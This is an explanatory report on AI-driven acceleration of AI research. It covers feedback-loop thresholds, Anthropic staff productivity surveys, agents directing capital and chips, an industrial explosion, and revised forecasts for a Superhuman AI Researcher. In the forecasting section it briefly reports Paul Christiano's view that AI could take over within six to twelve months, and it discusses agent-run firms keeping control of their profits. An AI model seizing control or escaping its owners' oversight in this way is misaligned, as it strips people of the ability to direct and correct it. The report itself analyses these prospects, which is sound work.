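OpenAI's pretraining loss improved much faster in 2026 than before, and the company credits this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. But none of this evidence comes from a company whose supply of chips had stopped growing, the case the model describes. Using this evidence to estimate a software-only explosion requires assuming that researchers would work the same way once the supply stopped growing.

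### How far is Anthropic from the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues sidestep some of these problems by asking how much more research gets done when a model scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their condition for software to keep speeding up multiplies three numbers:

r × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of software growth) > 1

They take r as 1 and estimate from past training runs that a doubling of software efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. To sustain the acceleration, research effort would therefore have to double with every 4.5 points, or rise by about 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

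The actual figure comes from staff surveys. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in April 2026 staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though they expect it to strengthen.

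The 9% per point is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it covers only labour. In Greenblatt's model, a fourfold gain in labour would multiply research effort by only about 2.1, or 5% per point.

The later polls don't change this. Staff with the best internal model reported about a twelvefold gain in October 2026, three times the April figure. Anthropic's own index rises by about 29 points a year, so if its scale is about the same as Epoch AI's, it rises by about 14 or 15 points in six months. A gain that triples over that many points grows by about 8% a point, roughly the same as before. To meet the condition at that pace, research effort would have to double about every two months.

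The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9%, because it depends on r. If software gets ten times as efficient each year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7% a point, which the 9% would pass and the 5% would not. Research input may also be growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If so, and if software is not also improving much faster than they assume, r is lower and the threshold higher.

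They also describe a way to estimate the effort gained per point without surveys. They multiply the number of extra copies of a model that one index point is worth by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Older work implies that one more point is worth running roughly 15–30% more copies. At 30%, a company would have to spend just over half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and at 15% even the entire budget would not be enough. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, but AI 2027 forecast 5–10% of a leading company's computing power. The 15–30% estimate dates from 2023 and combines two studies of different models, so the calculation is mainly useful for showing what would have to change.

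### Bursts that run out

A company that passed the threshold might not stay above it, because agents improve some parts of the software much more easily than others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two necessary parts, where agents speed up only the first. If each part takes half the computation and agents reduce the computation for the first part to zero, the process becomes twice as efficient and then stops improving until agents learn to speed up the second part.

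Some parts also have a limit. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and expect the largest gains where checking takes little compute, such as in making models faster to run. New model designs, which take an expensive training run to check, would probably come later.

Such a spurt would still show up on a capabilities index built mostly from checkable tasks, and for a few months it could look just like the start of an intelligence explosion.

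## What would change if agents directed the money and the hardware?

If software progress slows because chips are scarce, a company can try to speed it up again by buying more chips. Agents might one day earn the money for this. The argument is that agents will earn more on capital than people do, their owners will spend the gains on chips and power, and the extra chips will make better agents, which will earn still more.

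Agents have so far lost money in the real businesses with published accounts. Even if they became excellent investors, they would at first add very little to what people already spend on AI.

### What better investing would add

The loop runs on the total invested in AI, whoever decides to invest it. If an agent takes over a fund and buys the same shares that a human manager would have bought, nothing changes. Agent control adds only the difference in how well the money does, and only the part of that difference that goes into computing:

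extra AI spending per year = capital managed × extra yearly return × share spent on computing

Suppose agents manage $10 billion and earn 10 percentage points a year more than people would. If they put all the extra profit into chips and power, that would be $1 billion a year.

Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720–740 billion of capital investments in 2026, mostly in chips and data centres. The agents' $1 billion would cover about half a day of that spending. People are also raising the total quickly. According to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, the four companies spent $207 billion in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier. The $94 billion increase is nearly 400 times what the agents would add in a quarter.

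| Capital managed | Extra return | Share spent on computing | Extra AI spending a year | Compared with $730 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2 points | 20% | $40 million | 0.005% |
| $10 billion | 10 points | 100% | $1 billion | 0.14% |
| $1 trillion | 2 points | 20% | $4 billion | 0.5% |
| $1 trillion | 10 points | 100% | $100 billion | 14% |

The last row would matter, but it is the least plausible. An advantage of 10 points is enormous for an investor, and it would probably shrink as agents managed more money, because investors can beat the market only at the expense of other investors. Agents could keep a large advantage only by creating new value, for example by running businesses better.

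The extra profit also belongs to the agents' clients, who may prefer to spend it on something other than chips, such as a house. A client who wants chips has to choose between buying them now and letting the money grow. Over ten years, $10 billion becomes about $20 billion at 7% a year and $48 billion at 17%, but the client can't spend the extra $28 billion on chips until the end. An agent that invests well would also sell its AI shares if it thought they were overpriced. Investors cut the market value of the four big spenders by almost $900 billion after their third-quarter results, and agents might have done the same.

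More chips probably make better agents, but less than proportionally. In Ryan Greenblatt's model, the speed of software progress rises with research chips to the power 0.45. If the agents' $1 billion raised the supply of research chips by 0.14%, software would improve about 0.06% faster, which saves about five hours a year.

Agents could probably do more by using the existing AI budget more efficiently, and they have already shown that they can do this. The scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve wrote recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources. A 0.7% saving on $730 billion would be worth about $5 billion a year, five times the investment profits.

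### Speed, scale and firms without human managers

The formula treats agents as better fund managers, which may be too narrow. Agents can make decisions in minutes, and a company can run thousands of copies of its best agent. Agents could also run whole firms with no human managers, and these firms would reinvest all their profits in growth.

Faster decisions by agents would help least with adding computing power, which is where AI most needs speed. If a data centre takes six months to plan and finance and two years to build, an agent that planned and financed it instantly would cut the total from 30 months to 24. Anthropic buys much of its computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, and faster decisions would not make the chips arrive sooner.

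A stronger reply is that a firm can reinvest all its profits, so that its capital compounds. A firm that started with $10 billion, earned 30% a year and paid nothing out would have $1 trillion after about 17 or 18 years. At 100% a year, it would take less than seven years. Competition could push owners to reinvest, since a firm that paid out its profits would fall behind one that did not.

The evidence for such firms is poor so far. Luna's shop in San Francisco loses money, and people still handle its legal duties. A firm has legal owners, who can demand a dividend or replace the agent. For firms like these to speed up AI progress within a few years, agents would have to become far better at business, and the owners would have to let them keep control of the firm and its profits.

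### Sales already pay for chips

People already control a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which is used to make better models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates how fast the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown, using run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year.

| Date | Combined run rate |
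|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion |
| August 2026 | $105 billion |

The two companies use different accounting rules, which make Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI, but that can't explain a fiftyfold rise.

Anthropic's computing costs were 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter. Anthropic therefore earned about as much from three months of selling AI as the imaginary $10 billion fund would add in a year.

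Most of the money for AI companies still comes from investors, who are betting on future sales. Cunningham and colleagues note that the companies' budgets depend more on those expectations than on current revenue. Some investors are also suppliers. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over the coming years.

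This lets the loop grow faster than sales, but also makes it fragile. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost about $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, while its second-quarter revenue was running at about $46 billion a year. If sales stopped growing, Anthropic could not pay for the deals out of revenue.

The big data-centre builders are financially stretched too. The combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Bank of America thinks capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027.

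Revenue growth may also slow. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became good enough to sell widely in late 2025, which would have caused a one-off surge. ChatGPT caused a similar surge at OpenAI, whose revenue rose more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. Combined revenue grew at an annual pace of about elevenfold in the first quarter of 2026 and about sevenfold over the next four months, though the underlying figures are too rough to prove a slowdown. Some of the surge also came from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks Anthropic's growth may fall back towards the industry's once it has caught up.

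Money may not have been the tightest limit in 2026. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more than its chips could supply. Todd notes that the price of renting chips, which used to fall by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. At the higher price, the same money rents 23% fewer chips. If agents brought in more money to spend on the same supply of chips, part of it would only push the price up, although higher prices also give chip companies a reason to build more factories.

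### Can money and software together pass the threshold?

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, software progress keeps speeding up only if the software loop has a strength above 1. Their figures put it at about 0.6 (9% per index point, against the 15% needed). In a fuller version of the model, the loops through money add to the software loop, so the money loops would only have to supply the other 0.4.

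Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated this version, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Doubling the computing power for training adds about 4.5 index points. For the loop through training to have a strength of 0.4, each index point would have to raise a company's spending on computing by about 6%. Anthropic's spending rose 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If its models gained about 16 points over that time, which is the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, spending rose by about 8.4% per point. That gives the loop through training a strength of about 0.55 and brings the total to about 1.1, just over the threshold.

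Counting the extra experiments and data that money buys would raise the total. But Anthropic ordered much of that computing power long before the models of 2026 existed, partly with investors' money, so better models can't have caused all of the increase. The true total could be well above or below 1.

The loop through money is close to zero for the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three.

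The loop is therefore much stronger for one company than for the economy, because a company can draw chips, power and capital away from other uses. It can't do so forever. Revenue of $100 billion a year is about a thousandth of the world economy, and You and Bye calculate that if it kept tripling every year, it would equal today's entire economy in about six years. Within that time, either revenue growth will slow or AI will have transformed the economy.

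In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) present a model in which growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the effect of ideas getting harder to find. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The result depends on full automation of software research, which no company has achieved.

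### Better chips and more power plants

Money has to turn into hardware before it can speed up research. Agents could shorten this step by designing better chips, as AlphaEvolve has begun to do for Google, but a better design only improves chips that factories have not yet made.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. At that rate, factories will add 2.3 units over the next year for every unit of capacity today. If an agent's design doubled the performance of every new chip from tomorrow, factories would add 4.6 units instead. The total after a year would be 5.6 units rather than 3.3, or 1.7 times as much. This large gain would take a year to arrive even if testing the design and preparing the factories took no time.

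Making more chips takes longer, because it needs new factories and more electricity. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that building a power plant or a high-tech factory takes about one to three years, not counting permits. Their fastest example is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which took ten months to build.

Permits and politics can take longer than construction, or stop it altogether. An agent with unlimited funds would face the same planning hearings as human developers. Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over the past three years add up to $85 billion, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

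### The industrial explosion

These delays limit how fast each round can go, but the slower loops could still bring very fast growth by ordinary standards, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call an industrial explosion. Today, a country that doubles its machines but not its workers gets much less than double the output, because it has too few people to run the machines. If AI and robots did almost all the work, factories could make the robots that build and run more factories, and the shortage of workers would no longer hold output back.

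*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) makes the same argument with economists' standard growth models. Once an economy can buy labour with its output, as it buys machines, it can double both and so double production. If research also improves the technology, output more than doubles, so each doubling comes sooner than the last.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the possible speed of growth with hypothetical automated factories that can each build a copy of themselves in two years. If three quarters of the factories build copies and the rest make other goods, the number of factories grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half. If each doubling also made the factories 10% more productive, each would take about 9% less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take about 27 years in total. Physical limits would stop the growth long before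 that.

Robots might multiply faster than factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a $100,000 robot works five times as many hours as a person on a $50,000 salary. The robot would do $250,000 worth of work a year, cost about $25,000 to run, and pay for itself in less than six months.

This calculation uses today's wages, but the price of manual work would fall as robots multiplied. If it fell tenfold, the robot would do $25,000 of work a year, only enough to cover its running costs. But the robots would get cheaper too. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number ever made doubled. If robots followed the same pattern, making 100,000 times as many would bring a $100,000 robot down to about $2,500.

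AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast a fully automated economy would grow, using official US figures on what each industry buys from every other. These show roughly how much steel, machinery and construction it takes to make more steel, machinery and buildings. It concludes that physical output would double about once a year, compared with once every few decades now. *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, which takes the same approach, contrasts such rates with most economists' view that AI will add at most a few percentage points to growth. Much of the disagreement arises because most economists do not assume that machines will take over nearly all work.

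Natural resources would eventually limit the growth, but it is unclear when. People use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that covering less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts with solar panels could raise that use a hundredfold, which is between six and seven doublings. Some metals could run short sooner. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* estimated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces, although manufacturers would use less of them as prices rose.

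In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason to agree is that a factory can build a copy of itself without any new ideas, whereas software improves only when someone finds a better method, and better methods get harder to find. Davidson and MacAskill expect AI to start by directing human workers, before machines can reproduce without them. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who in early 2025 compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, also expect a gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

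## What dates do forecasters draw from this evidence?

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward by more than a year. Lifland and colleagues now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

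METR's finding influenced them more than any other evidence. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any error would overturn the main conclusion. Their methods give these dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
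| Research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

In Davidson's model, superintelligence arrives in about a year, but only if a software-only intelligence explosion happens. Most of the other methods rely on data from Anthropic, so the six rows are less independent than they look.

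### Research taste

The AI Futures Project treats research taste as the last skill AI needs before it can replace human researchers. Its simplest method estimates how good AI's taste is now and how fast it improves as models get better, then projects when it will match the best human researcher's. The method uses the recent pace of progress and assumes AI does not speed it up any further. The resulting date is July or September 2027, depending on whether Lifland and colleagues allow for uncertainty in their estimates.

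The dispute over whether Anthropic's progress has sped up by 1.5 or 2 times makes little difference to this date. Anthropic's models now gain about 29 points a year on the company's index, so they would gain about 19 points between November and July. At 1.5 times the old pace of 15 points a year, those 19 points would take ten months, moving the date to September. Even at the old pace, the date would be early 2028. These dates assume that taste improves in step with the index.

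The starting point matters more. If AI's taste is a year of progress worse than the forecasters think, the date slips by a year. Models did much worse than human experts in the TASTE test, and newer models did no better than older ones. But Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in August that put Claude Opus 5 level with expert humans, though on tasks with verifiable answers, which suit models.

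### What staff say about their own productivity

The project's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), introduced a simple rule for estimating when an Automated Coder will arrive. Coding uplift is how many times faster engineers produce software with AI than without it, and the rule is that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one leaves only what AI adds, which is 0 for an engineer who works equally fast with and without it.

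If uplift is u today, an Automated Coder needs an uplift of U, and the quantity u − 1 doubles every T months, the wait in months is

T × log<sub>2</sub>((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. What AI adds, which is the uplift minus 1, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.25 doublings. At five months each, that takes 21 months from August 2026 and gives May 2028.

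Changing any of the three numbers moves the date:

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

Anthropic's staff reported the uplift of 4 in April. The uplift of 1.2 is the top of the range in data on developers that METR published in February 2026, and METR thought those data were biased downwards. The required uplift of 32 is the middle estimate from the project's full model.

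The doubling time comes mostly from staff surveys. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain from AI rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. Claude Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt thought the true figure was longer.

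Staff probably exaggerate how much AI adds, but a constant exaggeration would only delay the forecast by a fixed amount. If they always report twice the true figure, that figure still rose twelvefold with the same doubling time, and the forecast date is one doubling, or five months, later. If the exaggeration is growing, the true doubling time is longer, and the error increases the further the forecast extends.

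In November, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated self-reported labour uplift to the level of a Superhuman AI Researcher and got mid-2028, their latest date. They think assuming steady exponential growth may be too conservative, partly because it ignores AI speeding up its own development, but that the self-reports may overstate the uplift.

The October polls at Anthropic show how much the forecast date depends on the uplift staff report. Staff with the best internal model reported an uplift of about 12, up from 4 in April. That implies a doubling time of 3.2 months, and if the answers described coding accurately, uplift would reach 20 around January 2027. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of an Automated Coder by then at one in ten. The polls were informal and covered a different group of staff, so they are poor evidence for bringing the date forward that far.

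### Anthropic's automation levels

Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated, and got a date of late 2027. Percentages are awkward to extrapolate because they can't pass 100, and the date depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August. If its share kept growing in a straight line, by about 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100% around February 2028. An S-shaped curve, a common choice for shares, assumes that the odds (the share Claude led divided by the share it didn't) grow by a constant factor. The odds rose from about 0.01 to 0.35. If they kept rising 35-fold every six months, Claude would lead 90% of the work by February 2027 and 99% by June. Two data points aren't enough to tell which curve is right.

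Neither curve reaches a Superhuman AI Researcher either. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, so a company could not yet dismiss its researchers. None of the work had reached level 5, full autonomy, so forecasters have no trend to extend and must assume that level 5 will follow level 4 after some delay. The last few tasks could also take much longer than the rest to reach level 5, which would delay the whole process.

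### Uplift per index point

Another method starts from how much each point a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of software research. Lifland and colleagues reason that recent points must have raised it by a larger percentage than earlier ones, and they extend this increase in a straight line.

The assumption makes uplift grow quickly. Suppose each of the next 15 points adds 5% to research productivity, each of the following 15 adds 10%, and each of the 15 after that adds 15%. Research would become about twice as productive as it is now after 15 points, nine times after 30 and 71 times after 45. If every point added 5%, 45 points would make it only nine times as productive. Anthropic's models would gain 45 points in about a year and a half at their recent pace.

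The method gives December 2027 if staff reports of labour uplift are accurate. It gives July 2027 if AI added nothing meaningful until 12 months ago, because the whole gain would then have happened in a year, making the increase steeper. Forecasters need at least three reliable measurements of uplift to estimate how fast a growth rate is changing, and they have only rough ones.

### Filtering the full model

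*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the project's full model, in which AI first automates coding, then research taste, and then improves itself without human researchers. The forecasters run the model many times with different values for uncertain quantities, such as how much a chip shortage limits research. They have data for only some of these values and guess the rest.

In November the forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast, the figure they derived from METR's findings. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was then February 2027. This is earlier than the straight-line date because AI keeps automating more research and because its research taste usually starts higher. In the median simulation, AI's taste matched a median researcher's in September 2026. The date gets later if the simulations must also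 show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because simulations that pass both tests tend to have slower growth.

The filter keeps a very small part of the original forecast. The previous forecasts were less than three months old, and even the fastest, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The dates therefore come from simulations with unusual combinations of guesses.

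The filter also takes the 1.7 as given, although METR would not be surprised if the overall speed-up were as low as 1.3. A forecaster who trusted the original model would expect AI's contribution to be 1.7 or more in 40 of 1,000 cases. If that forecaster also thought METR would get an estimate this high in 60% of those cases and 15% of the rest, there would be 24 high estimates among the 40 and 144 among the other 960. The chance that the contribution really was 1.7 or more, given METR's estimate, would be 24 out of 168, or about 14%.

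Lifland and colleagues trust METR's figure over their old model, which is reasonable because many of the model's inputs are guesses. But if the figure shows that the model was wrong, the model's date for what happens next also deserves less trust. They looked for the source of the error but could not reach strong conclusions. The February date is therefore the weakest in the table, even though it comes from the most detailed method.

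### How the forecasts have changed

The project's best-known forecast is AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) describes it as a story supported by separate numerical forecasts. A story needs one date for each event, so its dates may differ from those the writers thought most likely. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a milestone close to an Automated Coder, was 2030, while the model behind the scenario gave December 2028.

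The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model did, largely because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Lifland set his own median at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. Every revision since has moved the dates earlier.

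| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 revision | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, the AI Futures Project cited faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

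By August the forecasters wanted to rely less on time horizons, since nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. They added methods based on coding uplift and company revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. However, Kokotajlo chose the inputs to his versions by judgement, so the agreement partly reflects the consistency of his own views.

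The project has also checked the scenario's predictions against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to 75%. The scenario had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by the middle of 2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year for OpenAI against a predicted $18 billion.

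A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% average hid the most important measure, the uplift from AI. The forecasters themselves estimated that this uplift was only 17% of what they had predicted, and the average came mainly from things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Someone on the AI Futures side replied that revenue had since passed the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but it is weak evidence of whether AI speeds up research.

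Nine months later, the scenario looked too slow on this same point. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the forecasters reproduced the scenario's trend with a model and found that AI would speed up overall progress by 1.7 times around April 2027. If METR is right, Anthropic reached that speedup in November 2026, five months earlier.

AI is very unlikely to have gone from far behind schedule to well ahead of it in nine months. The February figure was the forecasters' guess about uplift, while the November one came from METR, which had seen Anthropic's internal data. At least part of the change therefore comes from new information about what had already happened. Others were surprised too, including Greenblatt, who according to thezvi had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

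One surprise at 4% odds does not prove that a forecaster is bad. But the model underestimated the speed-up before full automation, which the forecasters had lowered in December 2025 when they moved their dates back. They expected too large a speed-up in early 2025 and too small a one in August 2026, so their next estimate could be wrong in either direction.

### Other people's forecasts

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Barring a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He also thinks forecasters should have updated their dates months sooner, because AI companies had already been describing the same acceleration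 in public.

thezvi reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Christiano had earlier argued in an essay on "takeoff speeds" that the transition would be slow.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind in November. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* summarises his prediction that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He expects it to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, and the speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously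 wrong"* (2026).

The AI Futures update and Christiano's predictions are not fully independent forecasts. Thezvi presents both as reactions to METR's assessment, so an error in that assessment could make both wrong.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), published on Patel's podcast on 27 November, he gave a median forecast of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

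Wider groups of forecasters were also more cautious, though they answered before the latest evidence. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, how likely a threefold acceleration was, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%.

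METR's finding of a roughly twofold speed-up does not settle whether progress will become three times as fast by the beginning of 2027 and stay that fast for two years. The survey used a different measure, and METR called the results only suggestive because the sample was so small.

In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined it. Respondents also gave very different answers when asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year instead of the year in which it would reach a given probability. The AI Futures Project cites the survey as a reason not to rely on expert consensus, but the project's own dates have also moved by years.

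### What the researchers disagreed about

The interviews by Field and colleagues, published in March 2026, show some of the reasons for these differences. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements. Academics were more divided, and several thought it would need conceptual breakthroughs. Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

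Participants named computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI could generate plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. A PhD student said this might last because most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to spot the good ideas.

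Company researchers have seen more of the evidence, and one said that arguments about AI's limits had repeatedly turned out to be false. They also have reasons to be optimistic, since their employers have to impress investors, and believers are more likely to take jobs there. Academics face the opposite pressure. One participant said that people who raised an intelligence explosion in academic circles risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot".

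The interviews took place before Anthropic's progress sped up, and only one of the researchers sorted the answers into themes. The interviews are better evidence of why people disagree than of what they think now.

### Why the dates differ

Forecasters disagree partly because they are dating different events. Erdil's 2040 is for full automation, a much bigger change than AI that can replace AI researchers, which Lifland dates to 2027. The closest comparison is AI that beats human experts at nearly everything. Erdil gives this about 20% by the end of 2028, while Lifland and colleagues give it 35–65% by the end of 2027. Despite this gap, both think it could happen within about two years.

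The AI Futures dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Someone who expects governments or companies to slow it could accept all the modelling and still give a later date.

Forecasts of the same event depend heavily on whether progress on benchmarks carries over to ordinary research. Naam argues that it mostly doesn't. Between June and October, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario or METR's trend would predict, and Naam thinks the gap is widening. Redwood Research had earlier estimated that time horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that the gap did not seem to be growing quickly.

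The dates implied by every trend in the table depend on whether real work lags benchmarks by a fixed or growing factor. If the factor stays at three and time horizons double every four months, agents reach any given level on real work about six months after they reach it on benchmarks. If the factor keeps growing, so does the delay, which could reach several years.

A shortage of chips would similarly leave most of the dates for automating coding unchanged but delay whatever comes after.

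Forecasters also differ over how much to allow for problems they haven't thought of. In August, Lifland and Kokotajlo used the same model and had access to much the same evidence, yet their medians for an Automated Coder were more than two years apart. The dates by which they thought it 90% likely were about 40 years apart, April 2030 for Kokotajlo and October 2070 for Lifland. Halstead's median was January 2029, and his 90% date was January 2050. All three thought an Automated Coder could easily arrive in 2027 or 2028, so they differed mostly over how long it would take if it didn't.

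### What the methods leave out

All the AI Futures methods extend measures of research: taste, productivity, the share of research tasks that AI does, or scores on an index. None uses evidence on how much money or computing power agents control. The revenue method from August measures what customers pay AI companies, and people decide how to spend that money.

The December model also leaves out AI's possible effects on chip design, chip manufacturing and the wider economy. It gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of an Automated Coder. Lifland raised this to 60%, mostly to account for the missing effects and partly because he thought research might shift towards methods that need fewer chips. His adjustment is a guess, but it would mainly matter if software progress ran out, because new hardware takes longer to arrive than better algorithms.
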